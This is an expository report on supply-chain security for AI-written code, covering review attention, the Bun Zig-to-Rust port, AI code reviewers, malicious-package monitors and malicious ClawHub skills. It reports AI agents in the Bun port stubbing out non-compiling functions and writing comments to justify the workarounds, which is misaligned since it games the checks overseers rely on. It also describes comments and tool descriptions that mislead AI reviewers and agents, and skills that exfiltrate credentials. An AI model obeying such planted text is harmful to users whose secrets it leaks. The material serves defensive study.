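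By June 2026, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines of code had also fallen, to 46% of its early-2024 level for changes without detectable AI use and to 36% for changes with it. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's code output had nearly tripled. Bodkin and colleagues take this as a sign of declining attention, but not as proof. AI tools may write longer code that needs fewer comments per line, or may now make small corrections that people used to handle. Either way, a formal approval in 2026 probably involves less reading per line than it did two years earlier.

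#### What reviewers look for

Khojah and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool, and different participants saw the label on different passages. Participants looked at labelled code for up to 60% longer when it was complex, but the way their eyes moved across it didn't change, which suggests they were no more thorough. The researchers did not measure whether participants found more of the mistakes planted in the code.

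In a survey of 239 reviewers, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), respondents gave feedback a lower priority for AI-written pull requests than for human-written ones. They ranked coordinating with others, including the person who had prompted the AI, slightly higher. Giving less priority to feedback makes sense because an agent learns nothing lasting from a comment, but it also means that review passes on less knowledge.

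Security is easy to overlook unless someone asks about it. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 developers working with AI assistants. Most said they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, but none mentioned security in their first prompts, and only two noticed security problems that the task hadn't pointed out. The sample was small, and the developers were writing code rather than reviewing someone else's. The gap between what they said and what they did is still a reason to doubt reviewers who say they check AI-written code carefully.

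#### Whether more readers help

OpenClaw has had more people looking at its code than almost any other project, but Bathija found that many of them were seeing the same things. More than ten people separately tried to add the same search service, and four of them gave their pull requests identical titles. Six fixed the same language-setting bug, and five found the same fault that made the agent hang. Bathija attributes this overlap to contributors using the same few coding agents in the same way. The overlap may weaken the usual argument for open source, that somebody will find every bug if enough people look at the code.

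Duplicates are partly a good sign, because five people finding the same fault suggests that the project's users catch problems that get in their way. But security flaws often cause no trouble until somebody exploits them, so ordinary use doesn't reveal them. Ten more contributors using the same agent may find little that the first one missed.

OpenClaw's maintainers have responded by rejecting most pull requests. The share they merged fell from about 48% before the surge to under 9.3% after it. Maintainers of other projects merge about 85% of people's pull requests and at most 68.2% of agents', according to *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers merged 35% of proposals to restructure existing code but only 9% of new features. They merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors and 18.6% of those from people with more than five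 pull requests. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports the same tendency in other projects, where the submitter's characteristics matter most to whether maintainers merge a change.

A low acceptance rate shows that the maintainers are selective, but they may still accept code without reading it. One contributor sent 106 pull requests in a day, typically three seconds apart, which maintainers could reject without reading. Judging contributors by their record saves time, but records can be faked.

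Bathija published these figures in May, and they probably no longer describe the project. At that pace, OpenClaw would have merged a little over 300 pull requests a week, and the more than 16,000 in version 2.0 would have taken about a year. The maintainers must have started merging far faster over the summer, so each change probably got less human attention unless the number of reviewers grew just as quickly.

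### The Bun port

The best evidence for Steinberger's side comes from another project, Bun, which runs JavaScript programs. Bun has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a team of AI agents to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and makes the model he used. He wanted to eliminate a class of memory errors that Rust's compiler rejects.

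The work went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express each Zig pattern in Rust. Claude wrote the results into a guide, which he read.
2. He tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448.
3. For each file, one instance of Claude wrote the Rust version and two others looked for reasons why it was wrong. Up to 64 instances worked at the same time.
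4. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
5. They worked through the failing tests until Bun's whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

The finished change added just over a million lines. Reading it would have taken one person more than a year of full-time work at the rate Khojah and colleagues allowed, ten minutes per 77 lines. Sumner read a lot of it, comparing the old and new code side by side, but spent much of his effort checking that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He also watched the process. At one stage the agents, told to get the code to compile, replaced the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify such workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

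The test suite made more than a million checks on each of the three systems for which Sumner gives figures, and he confirmed that the agents had not skipped or deleted any tests. Even so, the port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, Zig always ran the code inside a certain kind of check, while Rust left the check out of the version that users receive. As a result, a step in Bun's development server silently stopped running in that version, although it still worked in the developers' test version. The port also fixed 128 older bugs.

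Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

The port shows that a team can replace a very large program without a person reading every line, but this team had advantages that OpenClaw's developers rarely have. The old version showed exactly what the new one should do. The existing tests were in TypeScript, so they worked whichever language Bun was written in. The person in charge had written the original, and because the new code closely follows the old, his team can still understand it. Nobody outside the team contributed to the port, so there was little need to check for malicious code.

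A new OpenClaw feature has no earlier version to compare it with. The agent that wrote the code may also have written its tests, which can then contain the same misunderstanding. Tests can replace much of the code reading when they were written independently and the right behaviour is already known. They are much weaker evidence for new features, and weaker still for pull requests from strangers.

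### Records of who wrote the code

If reviewers can't read everything, it would help them to know which changes an AI wrote and whether a person had thought about them. Three kinds of record give some of this information.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Author names and AI labels on commits | Who or what the contributor named as the author | Contributors can leave out the label or enter any name |
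| Agent transcript, the saved conversation between a contributor and their agent | What the person asked for and how the agent arrived at the change | The contributor can withhold, shorten or edit it |
| Source attestation, such as a SLSA Source Track record | Which accounts took part and whether the change met the project's review rules | An approval doesn't show that the reviewer read the code |

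Labels are the easiest evidence of AI authorship to collect and the least reliable. Bodkin and colleagues found traceable AI use in only 17% of pull requests by mid-2026, a figure they treat as a minimum. By comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Duma and colleagues had to remove 1,044 pull requests that their dataset listed as human work but that came from automated tools. A missing label is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the code. Human work can also be labelled as AI work, as when the TanStack attacker used the author name "claude".

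OpenClaw's maintainers don't much care whether AI wrote a contribution. Steinberger calls the submissions "prompt requests" and told GitHub that "we care if you actually thought about this feature". He asks for transcripts because they show how the contributor arrived at the change, and for screenshots because they can show that the contributor tested it. This evidence is useful because a polished pull request used to suggest that its author had put in some work, but an agent can now produce one for somebody who hasn't considered how the feature fits with the rest of the program.

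The eye-tracking experiment gives some independent support for this. The AI labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. Reviewers can use a transcript in the same ways.

Few contributors provide a transcript of their conversation with the agent. Steinberger told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had asked people for their prompts and that "very, very few actually cared". Some may have good reasons, since a transcript can include private files or passwords. Requiring transcripts would produce more of them, but they are nearly useless for spotting a dishonest contributor, because an attacker could have an agent write a convincing one. Transcripts are still useful for judging whether an honest contributor understood the change.

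None of these records shows whether any person understands the code that a project has accepted. Bodkin and colleagues propose a comprehension audit, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and, at short notice, have the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they can't, any release that depends on the work has to wait. The proposal is for companies that develop advanced AI, and no one could audit all 933 contributors to OpenClaw 2.0 this way. Auditing the foundation's paid maintainers would be more practical, starting with the parts of the Gateway that handle messages from strangers.

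## AI tools as reviewers

Since people can't read all the new code, many projects have AI tools read it as well. Developers give these tools three tasks, and a tool that does one well may do another badly.

| Task | What the tool examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Commenting on a proposed change | One pull request, sometimes with the rest of the repository | Comments for the maintainer who decides whether to merge it |
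| Searching a codebase for flaws | All of a program's code | Reports of possible vulnerabilities |
| Judging a new release | What changed between a published package version and the one before | A verdict that the release is malicious or harmless |

### Comments on a proposed change

OpenClaw's maintainers use AI tools heavily to review code. Maintainer Val Alexander told GitHub about running Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, on every pull request that comes from an AI. One click produces a review and an explanation of what each file does and how it changed. Another maintainer, Josh Lehman, said maintainers then often correct the submitted code themselves. The explanations save reading time, but a maintainer who relies on them will miss whatever Copilot leaves out.

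Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, measured how often AI reviewers catch known bugs. They took bugs that users had reported in well-known Python projects, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and had AI tools review that pull request. Their main test covered 174 pull requests from 11 projects. The best tools, which ran GPT-5.2 or GPT-5-mini and revised their own first drafts, pointed out the known bug about a third of the time. They found nearly half of the most serious bugs.

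Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial code reviewer, found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would have overrated its ability to find bugs.

The projects had merged all of these pull requests, so the tools were looking for bugs that had got past the maintainers. Finding a third of those is a gain, but it doesn't show whether AI reviews better than people do. The test was also easier than ordinary review in one respect, because the researchers had removed bugs that a model judged impossible to spot from the code change. AI models did the scoring too. The one that the researchers checked against human experts agreed with the experts' majority view on 71.7% of comments, so the percentages are approximate.

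In *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) turned human reviewers' comments into automated tests, one for each comment. An AI tool reviewed the original code, a coding agent revised the code to follow the review, and the researchers ran the test on the revised code. Four tools, including Claude Code and Codex, together solved only about 40% of the tasks. In one case, a human reviewer had pointed out that a database field limited to 200 characters would run out of space and should become an unlimited text field. Claude Code's review also flagged the limit but suggested increasing it to 400 or documenting it.

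The tools also raised valid points that the human reviewers had not, so the 40% figure understates their usefulness. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies. Even so, a pull request that draws no comments from an AI reviewer could contain a serious bug, and Pereira and colleagues advise against letting these tools decide what a project merges.

### Reports from whole-codebase searches

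Anyone can have an AI model search a public repository for vulnerabilities and send the results to the maintainers. The best evidence on how well this works comes from maintainers who receive these reports.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the vulnerability reports it received in 2025 were legitimate, according to *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) from the news site Axios (unrelated to the npm package). He shut down the programme that paid people for reports. By April 2026, he wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), worthless reports were no longer the problem. Almost every report now involved AI, they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and 15–16% described a real vulnerability. If both sets of figures are right, curl now gets at least six times as many genuine vulnerability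 reports as it did in 2025. The work has still grown, because someone has to examine the other five in six reports.

OpenClaw has a similar problem. In March 2026 Steinberger complained about "AI-generated slop that takes me hours to sift through", according to MEXC's *OpenClaw founder criticizes GitHub vulnerability reporting as AI-generated reports flood the system* (2026). He also said only administrators could see the reports in GitHub's system, which made it hard to share the work.

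A summary of Steinberger's April talk, *OpenClaw's Growth Amid AI Security Slop*, counts 1,142 reports, about 16 a day, with 99 rated critical. An AI model wrote the summary, and it gives OpenClaw far too few stars, so these numbers may not be exact. The news site quotes two to eight unpaid hours per report. At that rate, 16 reports a day would occupy between 6 and 22 people full time. According to the summary, Steinberger could not handle the reports alone, rushed fixes broke working code, and Nvidia now helps with the sorting.

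By Steinberger's own figures, OpenClaw had published 469 of the reports, or 41%, as advisories, which normally means that the maintainers accepted there was a flaw. That rate is well above curl's and casts doubt on his claim that most of the reports were slop. His criticism of the severity ratings is more convincing. One report gave the maximum score of 10 to a flaw in an iPhone feature that OpenClaw had not released.

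### Elastic's monitor

Judging a new release is a narrower task, because the tool only has to decide whether the changes look like an attack. Joe Desimone of the security company Elastic built a monitor for this on a Friday in March 2026, days after the LiteLLM attack. Desimone (2026), in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*, describes how it works:

1. The program checks npm and PyPI for new releases.
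2. It ignores any package that is not among the 15,000 most downloaded.
3. It downloads the new version and the previous one directly from the registry, without installing them or running any of their code.
4. It compares them and writes a diff, a list of everything that changed.
5. It sends the diff to a language model, which can read files but not change them, and asks whether the changes are malicious. The instructions list warning signs such as disguised code, unexpected network connections and misuse of install scripts.
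6. If the answer is yes, it sends an alert to the company's Slack.

Desimone developed the instructions using a malicious release of Telnyx, a Python package that attackers had hijacked that same day. The monitor ran on his laptop over the weekend and flagged nothing. On Monday night it reported Axios 0.30.4 as malicious.

The main change for the model to detect was the added dependency, which Axios had no reason to need. Desimone suspected a false alarm and checked the result several times. His email to npm's security address bounced and npm's reporting form returned an error, so he posted the details publicly. Elastic's security staff were already investigating an infected computer, and they learned from his alert how the malware had got there.

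The monitor raised no false alarms in those three days. Desimone had told the model to report only high-confidence cases, and he cautioned that he might have fitted the instructions too closely to a single example. He does not state the cost, but he chose a cheap model because the monitor had to analyse dozens of releases an hour.

In *From single pull requests to full software packages*, Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues put Datadog's cost of scanning a typical npm package at about 2.5 cents. At 50 releases an hour, that suggests a cost of roughly $30 a day, which is little for a large company but a noticeable expense for a volunteer.

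### Detection rates

The Axios alert is a single success, so larger tests are better evidence of how reliable this approach is. A detector needs to catch a large share of malicious packages (its detection rate) while wrongly flagging only a small share of harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 tools on the same npm packages. Two of them, SocketAI and IntelGuard, used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. SocketAI gave the model only the code, while IntelGuard first looked up similar known malware for the model to compare it with, and caught more than twice as many malicious packages. *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm* (Wyss, Tassio and colleagues, 2025) gives models only the changes between versions, as Elastic's monitor does.

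| Detector | Test data | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyss and colleagues, with GPT-4o | 209 malicious and 2,000 typical npm updates | 100% | 0.4% |
| IntelGuard, tested by Guo and colleagues | 6,420 malicious versions and 7,288 popular npm packages | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| SocketAI, tested by Guo and colleagues | The same | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| GuardDog, which uses fixed rules and no language model, tested by Guo and colleagues | The same | 89.9% | 2.5% |

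The 100% is probably too high. Only 46 of the 209 malicious updates came from real attacks on existing packages, and the other 163 were harmful copies of well-known packages. Some of the real attacks were also famous, so the model may have learned about them in training. *MalTotal* (2026) checked for this problem using 260 malicious packages published after its models came out, and its detector still performed well. The choice of model also matters. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.0 Flash raised the false-positive rate from 0.4% to nearly 4%.

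Small changes to the setup can matter as much. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models with different instructions and levels of randomness. The models missed few malicious packages, but in 51% of the setups, most of the packages they flagged were harmless. One model's score went from zero to perfect when the researchers changed only the randomness setting. The test used 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages, and most of the models were small. GPT-4.1, the only commercial model, made almost no mistakes.

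Datadog reduced false alarms by using two models in turn. A cheap model screens every change, and a stronger one investigates those it flags, for example by checking the author's account and earlier commits. On 690 test diffs, false alarms fell from 17 to none. The system also caught 95.5% of the malicious packages in Datadog's collection. These are the company's own figures, and 690 diffs are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is close to zero. A detector that raises false alarms on 0.4% of harmless diffs would have about a 6% chance of raising none in 690.

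Filters that save money can also hide an attack. When Wyss and colleagues monitored popular npm packages for almost three months, they skipped updates that changed no code or scripts, such as those that only changed a dependency. They reasoned that any dependency of a popular package would also be popular, so they would analyse its changes separately. But the Axios attackers added a new package with almost no downloads. The filter would probably have discarded the Axios update before it reached the model.

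### What 0.4% means at registry volume

Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when nearly all releases are harmless. At PyPI's volume, this would be true even of a detector that caught every malicious file and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of harmless ones.

1. PyPI received more than 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day.
2. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, collected about 92,000 packages from PyPI over 37 days, of which 216 were malicious. That is about 1 in 425. At the same rate, about 25 of a day's files would be malicious and 10,675 harmless.
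3. The detector correctly flags the 25 malicious files. It also flags 0.4% of the harmless ones, which is about 43.
4. Of the 68 files flagged, 25 are malicious, or 37%.

A file that this detector flags is therefore more likely to be harmless than malicious. This result is only approximate, because the figures come from different collections and one release can include several files. The false-alarm problem is much worse when looking only for hijacked releases of established packages, which are far rarer. If one such release appeared each week, the detector would raise about 300 false alarms for every real one.

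Montaruli and colleagues had the same problem in practice with a trained classifier that doesn't use a language model. At a false-positive rate of about 1%, it raised 180 correct alarms and 781 false ones. Lowering that rate to about 0.1% reduced the false alarms to 81, but it also reduced the detection rate from 83% to 43%.

Someone has to check each alarm. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false positives. Montaruli and colleagues cite interviews in which PyPI's maintainers said they had about 20 minutes a week for this work. Checking the 43 false alarms a day in the calculation would take five hours a week at one minute each.

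Elastic's monitor avoids much of this by following only popular packages and reporting only when the model is highly confident. With 1,200 releases a day and a 0.4% false-positive rate, it would raise about five false alarms a day, which one person can check. The monitor by Wyss and colleagues flagged a smaller share. Of more than 1.1 million updates, it analysed 7,661 and flagged seven, none of which the researchers confirmed as malicious. But Elastic's monitor would miss malware in the thousands of less popular packages, and an agent like OpenClaw may depend on some of those.

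### "If AI can write the code, AI can check it"

This argument appeals to projects that get more code than people can read. It depends on three premises:

1. The reviewer judges the code independently of whoever wrote it.
2. The reviewer has the information it needs.
3. If one AI tool misses a flaw, another will probably catch it.

The same model often writes and reviews the code, so the review is seldom fully independent. A model can still find some of its own mistakes. Pereira and colleagues found that every model they tested caught more bugs after criticising its own first review, although the gain for the strongest, GPT-5.2, was small enough to be due to chance. The agents that Sun and colleagues tested still missed about 30% of their own flaws. Self-review is therefore useful but weak evidence that code is safe, especially if the reviewing agent has followed the conversation in which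 the code was written and adopted its assumptions.

Missing information is easier to fix. SocketAI and IntelGuard used the same model, and most of the difference in their results came from the evidence each one supplied. But some of what a reviewer needs isn't in the files it reviews. The models that Ryan and colleagues tested missed about 75% of cases in which a package's name imitated a popular one, since recognising them requires knowing which packages are popular. A tool can look up which packages are popular, but it can't look up what OpenClaw's maintainers want a new feature to do unless they have written it down.

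The third premise is the weakest. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, complaining in May 2026 of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". Tools that find the same flaws probably also miss many of the same ones. Models from different companies can share mistakes too. All three models that Wyss and colleagues tested, two from OpenAI and one from Google, flagged the same harmless update, in which a developer had replaced a retired package with a placeholder.

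Using several tools therefore helps less than one might expect. In tests by Guo and colleagues, the best combination classified 97.2% of packages correctly, compared with 96.3% for IntelGuard alone. Adding a tool that raises many false alarms can make a good detector worse.

### Text that misleads the reviewer

A language model reads the comments in a file along with the code, so whoever wrote the file can influence the review. The maintainer of Little CMS, a colour-management library, added a comment to safe code saying that it might contain an overflow, a type of memory error. Within days he was getting reports of a "high importance vulnerability" in that code (Little CMS, *Vibe Security Researchers*, 2026). An attacker could try to make dangerous code look safe in the same way.

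Wyss and colleagues found that telling the models outright to approve an update didn't work, because all three treated the instruction as a sign of malice. But the researchers disguised malicious code in ways that got past all three. Newer models may be harder to fool, but attackers can test their code against those models before publishing it.

Projects can use a model from one company to write code and a model from another to review it. This reduces the risk that the writer and reviewer share blind spots, but doesn't remove it. Projects can also rely more on tests, which run the code and so aren't affected by misleading comments, but tests still miss most malware.

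The most useful protection is for a person to read and approve changes to the most sensitive parts of a project. In OpenClaw, those would include the code that handles messages from strangers, stores credentials or runs commands, and the jobs that publish releases. The maintainers should list these files in advance rather than let a model decide which changes are sensitive, since text that misleads the model about the code could also cause it to classify the change as routine.

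For other code, it is safer to use AI tools to block changes than to approve them. Somebody can check a wrongly blocked change or release in a few minutes, but users may have their passwords stolen if a tool wrongly approves one.

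## Skills and packages that an agent picks for itself

Lockfiles, cooldowns and release checks mainly cover code that somebody chose before the agent started work. An agent can add more code while it runs. If a user asks for a summary of a video, the agent may look for a skill on ClawHub, connect to a server that offers the right tool, or install a package that the language model selects. OpenClaw's maintainers have not reviewed any of this code, and the user may not know that the agent added it.

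An ordinary installer chooses a version of a package that a developer has named, but an agent can also choose the package. A cooldown in npm still applies when an agent runs npm, so it would block a package published that morning but not a malicious one that had been online for a month.

### Tool servers

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that an MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and the input it expects, and the model chooses among them. The model treats the descriptions as trusted, so whoever writes them can steer the agent without changing any code on the user's computer.

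Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that a server offering to search files may also run commands, and that the protocol has no way to detect this. One tool, MCPShield, records a hash of each server's configuration so that users can notice later changes. But if the server runs on someone else's machine, its operator can change the code behind a tool without changing the configuration.

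### What provenance can record about a skill

Most skills have no build step for provenance to describe, because users download the same files the author wrote. Provenance for a skill mainly shows who published it and whether the files have changed since. That helps someone who already trusts the publisher, but an attacker who publishes under their own account can also have an accurate record.

The harmful part may also be plain text, or be spread across several harmless-looking files. *MALSKILLS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a skill that claims to diagnose connection problems. Its instructions tell the agent to collect files for a report, its configuration file adds the user's cloud credentials to the list, and a script uploads the result to an outside server. A reviewer has to read all three together to see the theft.

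The same file access can be harmless in one skill and harmful in another, depending on whether the skill's stated purpose explains the access and where the data goes. One malicious skill on ClawHub, posing as a weather tool, read the agent's file of stored keys and sent the contents away. In March 2026 ClawHub (2026) rated another skill benign although it could read the equivalent file, because the skill needed a key from that file to look up scan results.

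A skill can also include instructions for the agent or the user to download something from elsewhere. The skill's hash doesn't cover that download, and whoever controls the download can replace it after the skill has passed every check.

### The first audit of ClawHub

The first large group of malicious skills on ClawHub used this kind of outside download. The security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills listed around the start of February and found 341 malicious ones (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). The post is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw agent that the researcher Oren Yomtov had set up and that regularly installed new skills from ClawHub. It's unclear how much of the audit Alex did, but Yomtov checked every finding.

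Koi attributes 335 of the 341 skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Their professional-looking documentation asked the user to install a "prerequisite" first. On a Mac, the prerequisite was Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month and that steals saved passwords, browser data, chat sessions and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi classified 111 of the skills as cryptocurrency tools. Others posed as YouTube utilities, and 28 posed as software updaters.

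Of the other six skills, three included instructions to install a fake login tool, and one was the weather tool. The last two contained working code for searching a prediction market, with a backdoor hidden among hundreds of ordinary lines. The backdoor ran during a normal search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation instructions would have missed it.

### Why the counts differ

The skills Koi counted as malicious installed malware, opened a backdoor or sent credentials to an outsider, though Koi gives no formal definition of the term. Later counts cover different collections.

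| Counted by | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first audit | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% |
| The security company Antiy, cited by Bhardwaj | ClawHub's historical repository | 1,184 | Not given |
| An earlier study, cited by Bhardwaj | 98,380 on several platforms | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 from seven registries | 400 | 0.27% |

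Antiy's count is high partly because it covers the repository's history, which can include skills that ClawHub has since removed. The second Koi figure may also include removed skills. If so, 7.7% overstates the share a user would have encountered that day.

One campaign, ClawHavoc, accounts for most of the difference between Koi's 11.9% and the later surveys' figures. Without its 335 skills, Koi's first audit would have found 6 malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%, close to the share that Wang and colleagues found. The 11.9% figure shows how easily one attacker could upload hundreds of near-identical skills to a new marketplace, but it's a poor estimate of the risk from a randomly chosen skill today. Koi also doesn't report how many people installed any of the malicious skills.

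Reports also mix up malicious skills with badly written ones. According to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*, Snyk scanned 3,984 skills and found 283 with critical flaws that exposed credentials. Those flaws come mostly from careless authors, like the unintended flaws that Li and colleagues studied. Wang and colleagues write that Snyk found 1,467 malicious payloads on ClawHub, but that is probably the number of skills with any security problem, since TechInformed reports that Snyk confirmed malicious payloads in only some of them.

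### ClawHub's controls

Bhardwaj notes that when ClawHub opened, authors could publish skills without a review, a signature or a declaration of what the skill needed to access. In February 2026 OpenClaw began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where a language model also reads the whole skill and summarises what it does. ClawHub automatically approved skills with a benign verdict, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones, and it rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill giving an agent harmful instructions in ordinary language "won't trigger a virus signature".

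Other evidence supports that caution. Bhardwaj cites MalTool, a project that used a language model to produce thousands of malicious agent tools, most of which VirusTotal missed. Signature matching works worst on newly generated malware, so VirusTotal probably does better on malware that criminals reuse, such as Atomic Stealer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined malicious skills on ClawHub between February and May, when VirusTotal and ClawHub's own scanner, ClawScan, were already screening uploads.

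In June ClawHub added SkillSpector, an Nvidia scanner that looks for hidden instructions and similar risks. ClawHub also began giving every skill a Skill Card that records what the skill does, who published it and where it came from. According to IT Brief Australia's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026), ClawHub verifies the card instead of relying on the publisher's description. The card is the closest thing a skill has to a provenance record, though ClawHub itself vouches for it.

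The system has since changed again, and OpenClaw's *Security Audits* now lists SkillSpector, the A.I.G scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, and a final analysis by ClawScan. An earlier edition of the page also listed VirusTotal. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. A skill that needs a password or runs commands can pass if its purpose explains why.

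Each skill gets a risk level, which describes how much power it has, and a separate status:

| Status | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pass | No visible issue above low risk |
| Review | Read the findings before installing, though the skill may be legitimate |
| Warn | A high-impact concern or warning sign |
| Malicious | Do not install |
| Pending or Error | The audit has not finished or could not be completed |

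A skill that publishes posts, for example, may get "Review" with medium risk only because it can act through the user's account. "Review" and "Warn" are useful to a person who reads the findings and decides. An agent that installs skills unasked needs a stricter rule, such as installing only skills marked "Pass" and leaving the decision on all others to its owner.

Even a "Pass" covers only the files the author submitted. ClawHub hides low-confidence findings from the public summary, and its scanners cannot inspect everything. A flaw in the version of A.I.G that ClawHub used prevented it from inspecting compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects any skill that contains them until Tencent fixes the flaw.

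OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.8 could also install plugin archives from the ClawHub marketplace without enforcing any integrity check, according to GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an advisory of 9 April. If somebody had altered an archive after ClawHub stored it, OpenClaw could have installed the altered copy even if the original had passed its audit. The advisory rates the flaw 6.2 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity, and mentions no attacks that used it. Upgrading fixes the flaw, but only ensures that users get the archive ClawHub holds.

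### Research on vetting skills

Researchers usually report a detector's accuracy as an F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills the detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. The score reaches 100% only if both shares do.

#### Formal analysis

Bhardwaj's SkillFortify tries to prove limits on what a skill can do. It works out which resources a skill's code could use and its level of access to each (none, read, write or full control), then compares the result with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that a skill that passes this check cannot exceed its declared access when run, as long as the program behaves as the mathematical model assumes.

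Even with this guarantee, a skill that declares access to email and the network can send the user's email to an attacker without exceeding its declaration. Analyzing the skill's code also can't establish what the agent will do after reading the skill's written instructions, because the agent decides what to do with them.

On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify found 250 of the malicious ones and raised no false alarms, for an F1 score of 96.15%. Bhardwaj also reports that the part of the tool that traces information flow found nothing that simple pattern matching had missed. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which says that the combination detects attacks invisible to pattern matching. The test set also drew on ClawHavoc, whose skills are nearly identical to one another and therefore easy for pattern matching to catch.

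#### Combining rules and language models

Wang and colleagues built MalSkills around the problem of evidence spread over several files. It works in three stages:

1. Fixed rules and a language model pick out sensitive operations in the code, instructions and configuration, such as reading a password file or sending data.
2. The tool links operations that handle the same data, so that it can follow a password from the file where it is stored to the address that receives it.
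3. Rules and a model judge whether the linked steps form an attack.

On 200 real skills, MalSkills scored 93% and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. Five existing tools scored between 5 and 87 percentage points lower. MalSkills' score fell to 76% with the weakest language model tested.

The researchers then ran the tool on 150,108 skills. It flagged 620, and they confirmed by hand that 400 were malicious, leaving about a third unconfirmed. That is a good result when nearly every skill is harmless. A 5% false-alarm rate would have produced about 7,500 false alarms, so the harmless skills in the test set were probably harder to judge than typical ones. Nobody knows how many malicious skills the tool missed in the larger collection, and the registries had not yet confirmed the 400 when the paper appeared.

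#### Disagreement between scanners

*ClawHub Security Signals* compares three scanners (VirusTotal, SkillSpector and a set of fixed rules) on 67,453 skills, using the latest public version of each. The scanners rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. All three flagged 0.69% of all the skills. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

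Some of this disagreement is expected, because VirusTotal looks for known malware while SkillSpector warns about risky behaviour by agents. Still, a clean result from one scanner is weak evidence that a skill is safe. According to Blockchain.News' *NVIDIA SkillSpector exposes scan gaps*, OpenClaw judged 0.31% of the same 67,453 skills malicious, or about 210. All three scanners had flagged about 465, so skills were often not judged malicious even when all three agreed.

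OpenClaw has released ClawScan as open source, so researchers can now test alternatives themselves. According to its pkg.go.dev page (*ClawScan*, 2026), the program runs several scanners on a skill, keeps their raw results and passes them to whichever judge the researcher chooses.

### Lookalike names

Scanners examine a skill's contents, but a user or an agent usually finds it by name. Koi counted 29 malicious skills named after ClawHub. Most had misspelled names such as "clawhubb" or names with random letters added, but one was called "clawhub", so someone who searched for the official tool by its exact name could have found malware.

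Attackers also add plausible words to a real name. ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite for Windows was called "openclaw-agent", which sounds like part of the project. A fake OpenClaw installer has appeared on npm too. A check for misspellings would not catch names like these, because they contain the real name spelled correctly.

OpenClaw's renamings have made this worse. The Hacker News (2026) lists Clawdbot as a former name, which the fake VS Code extension also used. The malicious weather skill looked for stored keys in a folder named after Clawdbot, so the old name was still in the program's files. If a language model was trained before the final renaming, its training data may include the project only under an old name, or not at all. If an agent running such a model searches for an add-on to "Clawdbot", an attacker who has taken that name has an advantage over the real developers, who have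 stopped using it.

A practical way to avoid lookalike packages is to follow a link from the project's own site or documentation instead of searching a registry. An agent's owner can list the exact packages and publishers the agent may use. Popularity is a weaker guide because lookalikes can also collect downloads.

### Package names that models invent

Language models also recommend packages that don't exist. If a model invents the same name repeatedly, an attacker can register it and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

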